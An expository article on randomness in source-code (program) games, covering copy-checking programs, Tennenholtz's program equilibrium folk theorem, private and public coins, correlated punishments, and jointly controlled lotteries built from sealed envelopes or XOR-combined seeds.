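# Randomized programs and shared randomness in source-code games

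## What is a source-code game, and where can chance enter it?

In a source-code game, or program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action on its player's behalf. An ordinary game, called the base game, defines the available actions and the payoffs for each combination of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, say that such games can model, among other things, smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, people who make mutually conditional commitments, and AI agents that can read one another's code.

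The programs may also flip coins. This changes what a program can do and what an opponent can check, since the opponent may be able to read the program's code without seeing its coin flips.

The usual base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here are from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), with Player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
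|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets exactly one more by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

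In the program game, players 1 and 2 submit programs p₁ and p₂. Player 1's action is whatever p₁ outputs after reading p₂, and player 2's action is whatever p₂ outputs after reading p₁. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. Opening the code creates new equilibria but does not remove the old one, because two programs that always defect are still best replies to each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every base-game Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes survives as a pair of constant programs.

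### The copy-checking program

In the best-known new equilibrium, both players submit the same one-line program, which cooperates if the other program's text equals its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other text instead, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither player has a reason to change.

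To check whether its opponent is a copy of itself, a program needs its own text for comparison. Some formal versions supply that text as an input, but Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, does without it. A machine cannot store a complete copy of itself, because it always contains more than the stored copy. But it can store its instructions once as data and use that data twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then to check the opponent's stored data. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, printed a 37-line BASIC program that does this, with eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines repeated as data, and an end statement.

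Several people found this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, which Howard heard about only as the 1988 article was going to press. Rubinstein's book restated the result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) named the concept and traced the trick to John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

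Howard also imagined a tournament in which every program meets every other program once. With the payoffs above, five copy-checkers among five unconditional defectors would score 17 each, and the defectors 9. (Howard's own payoffs were a little less generous to cooperation and gave 13 against 9.)

The weak point is the test for equality. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld notes that it fails if one program has an extra space or words the rule as "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Either change leaves the rule the same but makes the texts differ, so the two programs defect against each other and both players get 1. Howard had already noticed that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against nearly identical programs. One of Howard's suggestions was to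 compare only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rest of the two programs can then differ, but the subroutines must still match character for character.

Players who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write their programs independently probably can't count on a match. Later authors therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than to how its text looks. Some of these programs search for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate. Others run the opponent and check the result, and coin flips are very useful in programs of this second kind.

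### Which payoffs an equilibrium could give

Some standard vocabulary is needed to say how much a program game can achieve.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probability 1/2, independently of each other, each cell of the table has probability 1/4 and each player's expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.

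A player's minimax value is the lowest expected payoff to which the other players can hold that player, if the player responds as well as possible. Say player 2 cooperates with probability q. Player 1's best response is to defect, which yields 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q. Player 2 makes this as small as possible by setting q = 0, so player 1's minimax value is 1. (With three or more players, the definition that Cooper and colleagues use has the punishing players mix independently, without coordinating.)

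Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value, and strictly so if every player gets more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (2, 2) is strictly individually rational, (1, 1) is individually rational but not strictly, and (0, 4) is not individually rational, because player 1 could guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting.

Payoffs are feasible without correlation if some set of independent mixed strategies yields them in expectation. They are feasible with correlation if some joint distribution over the players' actions, possibly correlated, does. The distinction makes no difference in this Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player's payoff is 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if the player defects, so expected payoffs depend only on each player's separate probability of cooperating. It does matter in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players each choose a or b. If both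 choose a they get 2 and 1, if both choose b they get 1 and 2, and if their choices differ they get nothing. A shared coin flip between "both a" and "both b" gives each player 1.5 on average. Independent mixing cannot achieve this because the players' choices sometimes differ, and the best equal payoff it allows is 0.75 each.

A folk theorem says that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, where the other players' programs carry out the punishment.

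Such a theorem covers some lopsided outcomes. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. The expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5, both above 1, so a folk theorem implies that some equilibrium has these payoffs. Player 1 then needs some assurance that player 2's program cooperates half the time, and how much assurance is possible depends on where chance enters the game.

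### Four places for a coin

Rock-paper-scissors shows the differences. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who unpredictably chooses each move with probability 1/3 has an expected score of 0, the minimax value, against any opponent. Suppose player 1 wants to play this way in the program game.

Player 1 could mix over programs by rolling a die before submitting "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors". Duclaux and colleagues call an equilibrium in such mixtures a mixed program equilibrium, and Nash's existence theorem guarantees that one exists if the set of allowed programs is finite. This particular mixture does terribly in rock-paper-scissors because the die is rolled before the programs run. Player 2's program can read the submitted program and play the move that beats it, such as paper against "always rock", so player 1 loses every round.

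Or the program could output a distribution, from which the computer then samples. Tennenholtz's programs work like this. They end in an instruction such as DO(1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the computer picks the action according to those odds. Player 2's program can read the three fractions but there is no draw yet to read, so player 1 expects 0. (Strictly speaking, a machine that stores k binary digits can only get within about 2⁻ᵏ of a third.)

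A program can also read a private coin, a random sequence that no other program receives. Cooper and colleagues model the program as deterministic, with an infinite list of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Player 1's program might play rock if the first number is below 1/3, paper if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and scissors otherwise. Player 2's program can read that rule but not the number, so player 1's expected payoff is again 0. Unlike in Tennenholtz's arrangement, the program can use the number while it is still running, for instance to determine whether it runs its opponent at all. Oesterheld uses random bits instead. To do something with probability 1/8, a program checks whether its first three bits are all zero.

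Finally, the programs can share a public coin, a random sequence that all of them can read. If player 1's program applies the same rule to a public number, player 2's program can apply that rule too, work out the move and beat it, so player 1 again loses every round. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, a public coin lets the players coordinate. If both programs play a when the first public number is below 1/2 and b otherwise, each player's expected payoff is 1.5. Neither gains by deviating, because matching the other player's move is always the best reply.

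### Odds, draws and samples

The key factor in each of these cases is how much information player 2's program can get before it acts. It may get the distribution from which player 1's action is drawn, or the result of the draw. Or it may get samples by generating its own random numbers and running player 1's program on them. Each sample is an action that player 1's program could take, but not necessarily the one it will take.

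The table below gives player 2's expected payoff in rock-paper-scissors against three programs. In the last column, player 2 has one sample and plays whatever beats it.

| Player 1's program plays | Player 2 knows the odds | Player 2 knows the draw | Player 2 has one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Always rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |

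In the middle row, a player who knows the odds plays paper every time, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter of them, a margin of 1/4. A player who replies to a single sample wins with probability 3/8 and loses with probability 5/16, a margin of only 1/16.

Samples are also weak evidence about whether a program does what it should. A single "rock" is consistent with all three rows. If a program departs from an agreed action with probability q, k independent samples reveal the departure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.1, that is 10% with one sample and about 65% with ten. The samples must be independent because running the program ten times on the same random numbers gives the same answer each time.

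Source code reveals the odds when it contains an instruction like DO(1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but it may not in general, because a program is often easier to run than to understand. A large neural network is hard to interpret, and Cooper and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its output depends on its private random numbers at all.

In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each player has a belief about the opponent's code, which may be vague, instead of seeing the full code. They show that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, nobody can punish a deviation. The program equilibria in which players do not mix over programs then give exactly the outcomes of the base game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. A private coin flip hides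 less, because the opponent cannot see the result but can still read the rule that uses it.

### Programs that run each other

Among programs that run their opponent, the most natural one gives its own source code to the opponent's program as input and copies the action that program outputs. It cooperates against "always cooperate" and defects against "always defect". If both players submit it, player 1's program starts player 2's program, which starts player 1's program again, and so on, so neither ever outputs an action. Howard called this an infinite regress. Rubinstein adds that "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not really an algorithm, since it singles out no action when both players adopt it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule.

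A game has to assign payoffs to whatever the players submit, so every author needs a way to handle programs that never stop. Howard proposed limiting the time or the number of steps. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs that all halt against one another. Rubinstein gave each player a default action for when the machine does not halt, and called this arbitrary. The defaults can affect the result. In the Battle of the Sexes, there is a machine that best-responds to every opposing machine if both defaults are b, but none if the defaults differ.

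When programs can flip coins, the halting requirement can be slightly looser. Cooper and colleagues require that the programs halt against each other with probability 1. A program that flips a coin until it gets heads meets this requirement, even though it would run forever on an endless row of tails, because the probability of n tails in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. If a set of programs doesn't meet the requirement, the payoffs are undefined, and a program counts as a best response if it does at least as well as every alternative that does meet it. For wider classes of programs, they add restrictions to stop a player from using non-halting as a tactic, for example by submitting a program that loops forever once it finds that another program has played the wrong action.

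The rest of the theory assumes that programs halt with probability 1. The two action-copying programs above, which use no randomness, always run forever. Giving each a small chance of cooperating without running the opponent is enough to make them halt with probability 1.

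## Can a program be held to a mixed strategy when nobody sees its coin?

The copy-checking program can also enforce random behaviour. Some games need this, such as the fight-or-relinquish game in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010).

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

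Fighting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to fight, as with defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But here no cell of the table gives both players more than 2, so both can average more than 2 only if they randomize.

Suppose each player relinquishes with probability r, independently of the other. A player gets something only by fighting, which happens with probability 1 − r, so the expected payoff is (1 − r)(2(1 − r) + 10r) = 2 + 6r − 8r². This is highest at r = 3/8, where each player gets 3.125. No independent mixtures give the players a higher equal payoff, because their payoffs are equal only if they relinquish with the same probability.

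Each player has a strong incentive to cheat by always fighting, which earns 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5 against an opponent who relinquishes with probability 3/8. The opponent couldn't detect the cheating from the action alone, since a player who keeps the agreement also fights most of the time.

### One text for every player

Tennenholtz solves this with a program that works for any number of players. All of them submit the same text, which starts with a list of mixed strategies written as numbers. The list contains each player's agreed mixture and, for every player i, the mixtures the others can use to hold i to the minimax value. With n players there are n agreed mixtures and n(n − 1) punishing ones, so three players need nine mixtures.

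Players who submit the same text can still act differently, because the programming language has a term for the number of the player whose program is running. When the program runs for player j, it takes these steps:

1. It compares player 1's text with its own, unless j is 1. If the texts differ, it plays j's part of the punishment for player 1 and stops.
2. It does the same for player 2, player 3 and so on, always skipping j.
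3. If all the texts match, it plays j's agreed mixture.

For fight-or-relinquish, the list has four entries. Both agreed mixtures are "relinquish with probability 3/8", and both punishments are "always fight", which limits the other player to a payoff of 2. A player who submits "always fight" hoping to get 5 therefore gets 2.

Tennenholtz's theorem is that a set of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible without correlation and individually rational. The construction proves one direction. If everyone submits the text, everyone plays the agreed mixture and gets the agreed payoff. If player i alone submits something else, every other program finds the mismatch and plays its part of the punishment for i. Player i then gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the agreed payoff, and so has no reason to switch. (If two players deviated at once, the program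 would punish the one with the lower number, but a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player.)

Tennenholtz doesn't spell out the other direction, but the argument is short. The programs output mixtures and the draws are independent, so the equilibrium payoffs must be feasible without correlation. They must also be individually rational. In a two-player game, some fixed mixture guarantees a player at least the minimax value whatever the opponent does, so a player who got less could do better by submitting a program that always outputs that mixture.

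With three or more players there may be no such mixture. But programs in Tennenholtz's language can examine submitted texts only by testing whether two are equal, so they respond identically to all unfamiliar texts. A player can work out that response and submit an unfamiliar text that plays the best reply to it, which by definition earns at least the minimax value.

### Why the hidden draw does no harm

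In this construction no player checks another's coin flip. A player who relinquished 30% of the time instead of 37.5% would raise their expected payoff from 3.125 to 3.5 if this went unpunished. An observer who saw only actions would need roughly 300 of them to tell the two frequencies apart by the usual statistical standards. But the odds are part of the program's text, so the player can only change them by submitting a different text, and comparing the texts reveals this with certainty before anyone acts.

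The player also cannot change course after the draw, because the program is already running. If it draws "relinquish", the player gets 0, even though fighting would have given an expected payoff of 5. Similarly, the program carries out a threatened punishment that lowers the player's own payoff, even if the player would rather not when the time comes.

Repeated games lack both of these advantages. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) sets out the standard model, in which players respond to one another's past actions and not to the odds behind them. If a player shifts the odds but still uses only the agreed actions, nobody can be sure that anything has changed. The equilibrium therefore has to make the player indifferent between the actions in the mixture. If one action yields a higher payoff today, it must lead to lower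 payoffs later.

This can lead to a large loss in payoff. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) gives an example in which a long-lived player 1 meets a new player 2 in every round.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

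Player 1 would like to choose U and D with probability 1/2 each. L is then a best reply for player 2, and player 1 averages 3. If later opponents can see the probabilities player 1 used, a sufficiently patient player 1 can get 3 in equilibrium.

If only the actions are visible, player 1 can get at most 2. Player 2 has no reason to play L unless player 1 randomizes, so player 1 must be indifferent between U and D. But D gives player 1 at most 2 in the current round. Let v be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff, averaged over the rounds with less weight on later ones. If player 1 starts with D, it gets at most a weighted average of 2 and v. If v were above 2, this average would be less than v, so player 1 would not be willing to play D in the equilibrium that yields v.

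The loss comes from the short-lived opponents. Fudenberg and colleagues note that when all players are long-lived and patient, hiding the odds generally causes no loss. Such players don't need mixtures for normal play, since in fight-or-relinquish, for instance, they could take turns relinquishing. They may need mixtures for punishments, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a folk theorem that allows mixed punishments even if only actions are visible. Their proof adjusts the punishers' later payoffs so that the punishers are indifferent among the actions they mix.

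The adjustment to later payoffs depends on how much weight the players put on the future. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) looks for equilibria that are robust to changes in this weight and finds that mixed actions become difficult to enforce. Tennenholtz's program game has no later payoffs to adjust and does not need them.

### Why punishments need a coin at run time

The punishment in fight-or-relinquish is a fixed action, but in some other games a fixed punishment is too weak. Kalai and colleagues show this by splitting "fight" into two styles, A and B. If both players fight but choose different styles, player 1 (the trend setter) gets 3 and player 2 (the copier) gets 1. If they fight in the same style, the trend setter gets 1 and the copier gets 3. The other payoffs are unchanged.

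To hold the trend setter to 2, the copier has to choose between A and B with equal probability. If the copier's program always punishes with A instead, the trend setter can read this, submit a program that plays B, and get 3.

Requiring a fixed punishment would destroy some agreements. Suppose the trend setter relinquishes with probability 0.4 and the copier with probability 0.25, and each chooses a style by a fair coin flip when fighting. The expected payoffs are 2.4 for the trend setter and 3.9 for the copier. This is a program equilibrium if the punishment is an even mixture, because a deviating trend setter then gets at most 2. With a fixed punishment, the trend setter would deviate to get 3.

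As in rock-paper-scissors, flipping the coin before submitting a program doesn't help, because the trend setter's program could read the result and play the other style. A pseudorandom generator with its seed in the program's text doesn't help either, because the trend setter's program can run it and get the same result. The draw has to happen at run time and come from a source the other program can't read.

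Kalai and colleagues face this difficulty in their model, where players choose "commitment devices" that respond to each other but cannot randomize. Instead, the players flip coins when choosing a device. To keep the punishment unpredictable, Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that could respond to the punishing action stored in the opponent's device. They note that programs that output mixtures make it easier to punish, but that flipping a coin in one's head may be less demanding than building a device that randomizes.

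A program can also punish a deviator by predicting its action. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) has each program run an unfamiliar opponent's program and choose the most harmful reply to its output. In the game with two styles, the copier's program would match the trend setter's style every time and hold the trend setter to 1, which is less than the minimax value of 2. But this relies on Fortnow's requirement that programs be deterministic. If the trend setter's program could flip a private coin between A and B, the copier's simulation would reveal only a sample, and the trend setter would again get at least 2.

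Tennenholtz's theorem has a further weakness with three or more players, because the punishers flip their coins independently. Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose a or b to punish player 1. Player 1 names either "both a" or "both b", and gets 0 if players 2 and 3 choose that pair and 1 otherwise. If the punishers mix independently, their best strategy is to flip a fair coin each, which gives player 1 3/4 on average. If they could coordinate on "both a" half the time and "both b" the other half, player 1 would average only 1/2. The theorem uses the higher value, so it excludes some outcomes that coordinated punishment could support.

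### What the construction leaves out

The agreed mixtures must be independent too, which is wasteful in fight-or-relinquish. When both players relinquish with probability 3/8, both fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time, so in more than half of all cases nobody gets the 10. If exactly one player relinquished each time, chosen by a fair coin that both could read, each would average 5. Tennenholtz acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem doesn't cover mixtures of programs, and Kalai and colleagues call it a partial folk theorem for this reason. (They give 3⅛ as the best equal payoff for the version with two styles. It is actually slightly higher there, about 3.14, because the players can do a little better by always fighting in different styles and relinquishing with different probabilities.)

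Finite precision is a smaller problem. Three binary digits are enough to represent 3/8, but no finite number of digits represents 1/3 exactly. With eight digits, a program for rock-paper-scissors can at best play one move with probability 86/256 and the others with probability 85/256 each. An opponent who reads the program can then win by 1/256 per game on average. Such errors may break agreements that give a player barely more than the minimax value. Tennenholtz says that the results can be adapted to finite precision but leaves out the details. A program with loops could produce exactly 1/3 by flipping two fair coins and starting over whenever both land heads, but Tennenholtz's language has no loops.

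A bigger practical problem is that Tennenholtz's program is as brittle as the simple copy-checker. If one player writes 0.375 instead of 3/8, both programs find a mismatch and fight, and each player gets 2 instead of 3.125.

The definition of program equilibrium doesn't count this as a defect, because reformatting the code only hurts the player who does it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist who saw Cooper and colleagues' work at a conference found it strange that nobody had built robustness into the solution concept. Oesterheld thinks the right standard is hard to define. A harmless change should be fine, but it is less clear how severely a program should punish someone who cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. Tennenholtz's program applies the full punishment in both cases.

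Finally, a program's text shows the intended odds, but not whether the random source follows them. Tennenholtz assumes a fair source, as do Cooper and colleagues. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on who operates the source. Suppose each player's own hardware makes the draw, and player 1 has rigged its generator to always yield "fight". Player 1's program text is unchanged, so player 2's program finds a match and relinquishes with probability 3/8 as agreed. Player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 5/8 × 2 = 1.25, which is less than player 2 would have got by always fighting.

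## What does a public coin add, and can the players make one themselves?

In fight-or-relinquish, a public coin that determines who relinquishes raises the best equal payoff from 3.125 to 5. To enforce this, both players submit the same text, which takes these steps:

1. It compares the other program's text with its own, and fights if they differ.
2. If the texts match, it reads the first public number. If the number is below 1/2, player 1's program fights and player 2's relinquishes. Otherwise they do the reverse.

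A player who submits any other text faces an opponent who always fights, and so gets at most 2.

The threshold can be any p between 0.2 and 0.8, because the programs are in equilibrium as long as both expected payoffs, 10p and 10(1 − p), are at least 2. In other games, the programs can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each cell of the payoff table, with each piece as long as the cell's agreed probability, and play the cell in whose piece the public number falls. They still use private coins for any punishment that has to be unpredictable. This method lets two players reach every individually rational payoff pair that is feasible with correlation. In fight-or-relinquish, these pairs form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2).

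### Why the loser of the toss does not back out

The player who loses the toss gets 0 and would have got 2 by fighting. But as with a private draw, the program is already running by then. The player chose it before the toss, when the choice was between an expected payoff of 5 and a payoff of at most 2.

If players could replace their programs after seeing the number, the agreement would collapse. The loser would switch to "always fight" to get 2 instead of 0, and the winner would get 2 instead of 10.

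A coin that the players see before they submit their programs still helps a little. It can select between agreements, but each agreement must give both players at least 2, or the loser of the toss would refuse. If the programs have only private coins after that, the players' best agreement has the loser relinquish with probability 1/2 and the winner with probability 1/4. The winner then expects 3/4 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 10) = 4.5 and the loser expects 2. Before the toss, each player expects 3.25, which is barely more than 3.125.

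### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory has an older way to use a shared random event, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if the players then have "no temptation to play a different action" (*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, 2013).

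The coin flip between "both a" and "both b" in the Battle of the Sexes meets this condition. But in fight-or-relinquish, a player who is told to relinquish gets 0 by obeying, and would get 2 by fighting if the other player fights, or 10 if the other relinquishes. So in any correlated equilibrium both players always fight, and the payoffs are (2, 2).

Kalai and colleagues trace the difference to what a player can influence. A player who has received a message from Aumann's device can no longer affect what the others do, even by disobeying it. In the program game, a player who doesn't want to follow the coin has to submit a different program, and the opponent's program responds to the change. But Aumann's players need only a trustworthy source of messages, while the players of a program game need code that others can read and that its owner cannot override.

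### Harsher punishment needs a hidden coin

With three or more players, correlation can also make punishments harsher, but an ordinary public coin isn't enough.

In the three-player game where independent punishers can hold a player to 3/4 and coordinated ones to 1/2, players 1 and 2 are the punishers. They each choose H or T, and player 3 chooses A or B. Player 3 gets 0 for choosing A when both punishers play H, 0 for choosing B when both play T, and 1 otherwise. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a version of this game with all of player 3's payoffs lowered by 1. *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to the minmax payoff?* (Gossner and Hörner, 2006) presents the game as a story about two lovers who want to meet at one of two places and a chaperone, the duenna, who can watch only one place.

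To see where the 3/4 comes from, suppose players 1 and 2 independently play H with probabilities p and q. Then A fails with probability pq and B fails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4. Player 3 can therefore get at least 3/4 by choosing the action less likely to fail. If players 1 and 2 use fair coins, player 3 gets exactly 3/4.

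If the punishers coordinate, playing H, H half the time and T, T the other half, they can hold player 3's payoff down to 1/2. They can't push it any lower, because the probabilities of H, H and T, T can't add up to more than 1. An agreement that gives player 3 a payoff of 0.6 is therefore enforceable with correlated punishment but not with independent punishment.

The punishers can't use a public coin for this, because player 3's program reads it too. If they play (H, H) when the public number is below 1/2 and (T, T) otherwise, player 3's program can play B in the first case and A in the second, and get 1 every time. The punishers would do better to ignore the public coin and flip private ones. Gossner and Hörner write that the lovers can raise their chance of meeting from 1/4 to 1/2 only if they coordinate secretly.

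This affects the minimax value in each model. Cooper and colleagues give the public coin to every program, including a deviator's, and use the minimax value for independent punishers (3/4 in this game) even with the coin. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* uses the value for correlated punishers (1/2) and notes that linear programming can find the punishment.

In repeated games, punishers can sometimes use their own past play as a secret coin. In one of Gossner and Hörner's examples, everyone learns after each round only whether the lovers chose the same place. If they did, each lover knows which place it was, but the duenna doesn't. The lovers then return there in the next round, or choose at random if they missed each other, which raises their chance of meeting without her in that round to 3/8.

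A difference in memory can have a similar effect. Punishers can follow a shared pattern that looks random to a player who can't remember enough of it. Bavly and Peretz prove that the correlation the punishers can achieve this way is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to the punished player's, so it is negligible if that player remembers far more than they do.

A one-shot program game has no past play that could supply a secret, and a deviator's program can read all of the punishers' source code. The secret has to come from elsewhere, such as a random sequence that only the programs of players 1 and 2 receive.

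### A coin from two sealed envelopes

So far the public coin has come from outside the game, but Kalai and colleagues show how two players can produce one themselves. In their example, the players compete for something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each player either insists or yields. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything.

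A fair contract could have a mediator flip a coin to decide who insists. The players can do without the mediator if each submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Under the contract, player 1 insists if the numbers match and player 2 insists if they don't. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes a match 50% likely, whatever number the other player submits, and so secures an expected payoff of 2.5.

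This is a jointly controlled lottery. Each player contributes some randomness, and the result is fair as long as at least one player contributes honestly. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Manuel Blum's work on flipping a coin by telephone and to a book by Aumann and Michael Maschler.

The envelopes have to stay sealed until both players have submitted them, because a player who saw the other's number first could choose the result. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three large primes, and the contract depends on whether the two numbers have the same number of prime factors. Each player knows how many primes they multiplied, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can work it out in practice. After signing, both players reveal their factors, which anyone can check by multiplication.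 *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, adds that the players can repeat this to produce as many random bits as they need.

Such a contract also has to penalize silence, because a player who reveals second and sees that they have lost the toss may prefer not to reveal. It should reject identical submissions too. Otherwise, player 1 could copy player 2's number, wait for player 2 to reveal the factors, and repeat them to force a match.

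### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues build the same kind of lottery into their commitment devices. They prove that every finite two-player game has a single set of devices whose equilibria yield all the individually rational payoffs that are feasible with correlation.

Each player submits a device with three parts:

- a joint distribution over the cells of the payoff table, which is the agreement the player proposes
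- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action.

If the two proposed distributions are identical, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. The result serves as the public coin, and the devices play the cell whose piece of the interval contains it. If the distributions differ, each device plays its own fallback action.

In fight-or-relinquish, both players might propose that player 1 fights alone if the coin is below 1/2 and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If their numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the coin is 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

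In equilibrium, both players propose the agreed distribution, draw their numbers uniformly from the interval, and draw their fallback actions from the mixture that holds the other player to the minimax value. To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose player 2 follows this strategy and player 1 considers deviating.

Player 1 cannot change the coin's distribution by choosing a different number. Say player 1 always submits 0.7. If player 2's number is below 0.3, the sum and the coin both lie between 0.7 and 1. If player 2's number is above 0.3, the sum lies between 1 and 1.7, and subtracting 1 gives a coin between 0 and 0.7. Player 2's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the coin is too.

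The same argument works for any other number. If we bend the interval into a circle of circumference 1, adding player 1's number rotates the circle. A rotation moves every piece without changing its length, so each cell keeps its agreed probability. Because this holds for each number player 1 could submit, it also holds if player 1 picks the number at random by any method that doesn't depend on player 2's number.

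The other way for player 1 to deviate is to propose a different distribution. Both devices then play their fallback actions. Player 2's fallback comes from the minimax mixture, so player 1 gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the agreed payoff. Neither deviation helps player 1, and the same is true for player 2.

In this equilibrium, a player does equally well with any number, so neither player has a strict incentive to choose uniformly at random. But only a uniform choice is safe from exploitation. If player 2 learned that player 1 always submits 0.7, player 2 could submit 0, making the coin 0.7, and get the 10 every time.

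The devices are also voluntary. Each player can decline to propose a distribution and choose an action of the base game instead, and the opponent's device can't respond to which action they chose.

The construction uses infinitely many devices, but the players can approximate it with finitely many. If they draw their numbers from 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, they can carry out any agreement whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. The payoffs (5, 5) in fight-or-relinquish need only n = 2. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues prove that a finite set of devices can exactly yield every feasible and individually rational payoff only if these payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In fight-or-relinquish they form a triangle, so no finite set is enough.

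### Why the players must mix over programs

Kalai and colleagues point out two difficulties that don't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. First, no single cell of the fight-or-relinquish game gives both players more than 2, so a one-shot agreement needs a lottery. Second, some punishments have to be unpredictable, but the devices cannot randomize. The players therefore draw their fallback actions in advance, and no device can respond to the opponent's fallback. Kalai and colleagues mention that one could instead allow devices that respond to it, and have each player's own device punish any opponent who uses one.

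In both cases the random choice happens when the players pick their devices. It must happen then because two given devices always produce the same cell, so the players can average over several cells only by submitting different devices on different occasions.

Tennenholtz's programs can output mixtures, but these alone can't correlate the players' actions, because the computer makes the final draws independently. Without a public coin, the two texts are the only input the programs share, so the programs can respond to a common random event only if the players choose their texts at random. Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out such mixing over programs, so it yields a smaller set of payoffs than the commitment folk theorem, even though Tennenholtz's programs can do more than that theorem's devices.

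According to the published paper, the same technique also correlates punishments when there are more than two players, because the punishers can jointly choose the punishing actions. This works only if the deviator's device cannot respond to the numbers the punishers submitted. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* had treated this as an open modelling choice, asking whether each group of players should have devices that only its members can see.

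### Seeds in the source code

Ordinary programs can use the same idea. Each player writes a seed, which is a random string of k bits, into their program. The programs combine the seeds with XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1010 combine to 1100.

If player 2 picks each bit of their seed by flipping a fair coin, each bit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever player 1's seed is. With more players, the programs combine all the seeds, and the result is uniformly random as long as at least one player chose a uniformly random seed independently of the others.

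In fight-or-relinquish, the players can make a shared coin from a one-bit seed each. Each program compares the other's source code with its own, ignoring the line that contains the seed, and fights if anything else differs. Otherwise, it combines the two bits. Player 1 alone fights if the result is 0, and player 2 alone fights if it is 1.

A player who changes only the seed still faces 50–50 odds, while changing anything else leads the opponent to fight. A program that reads the opponent's seed and adjusts its own to win the toss would therefore make the opponent fight, because its text differs in more than the seed.

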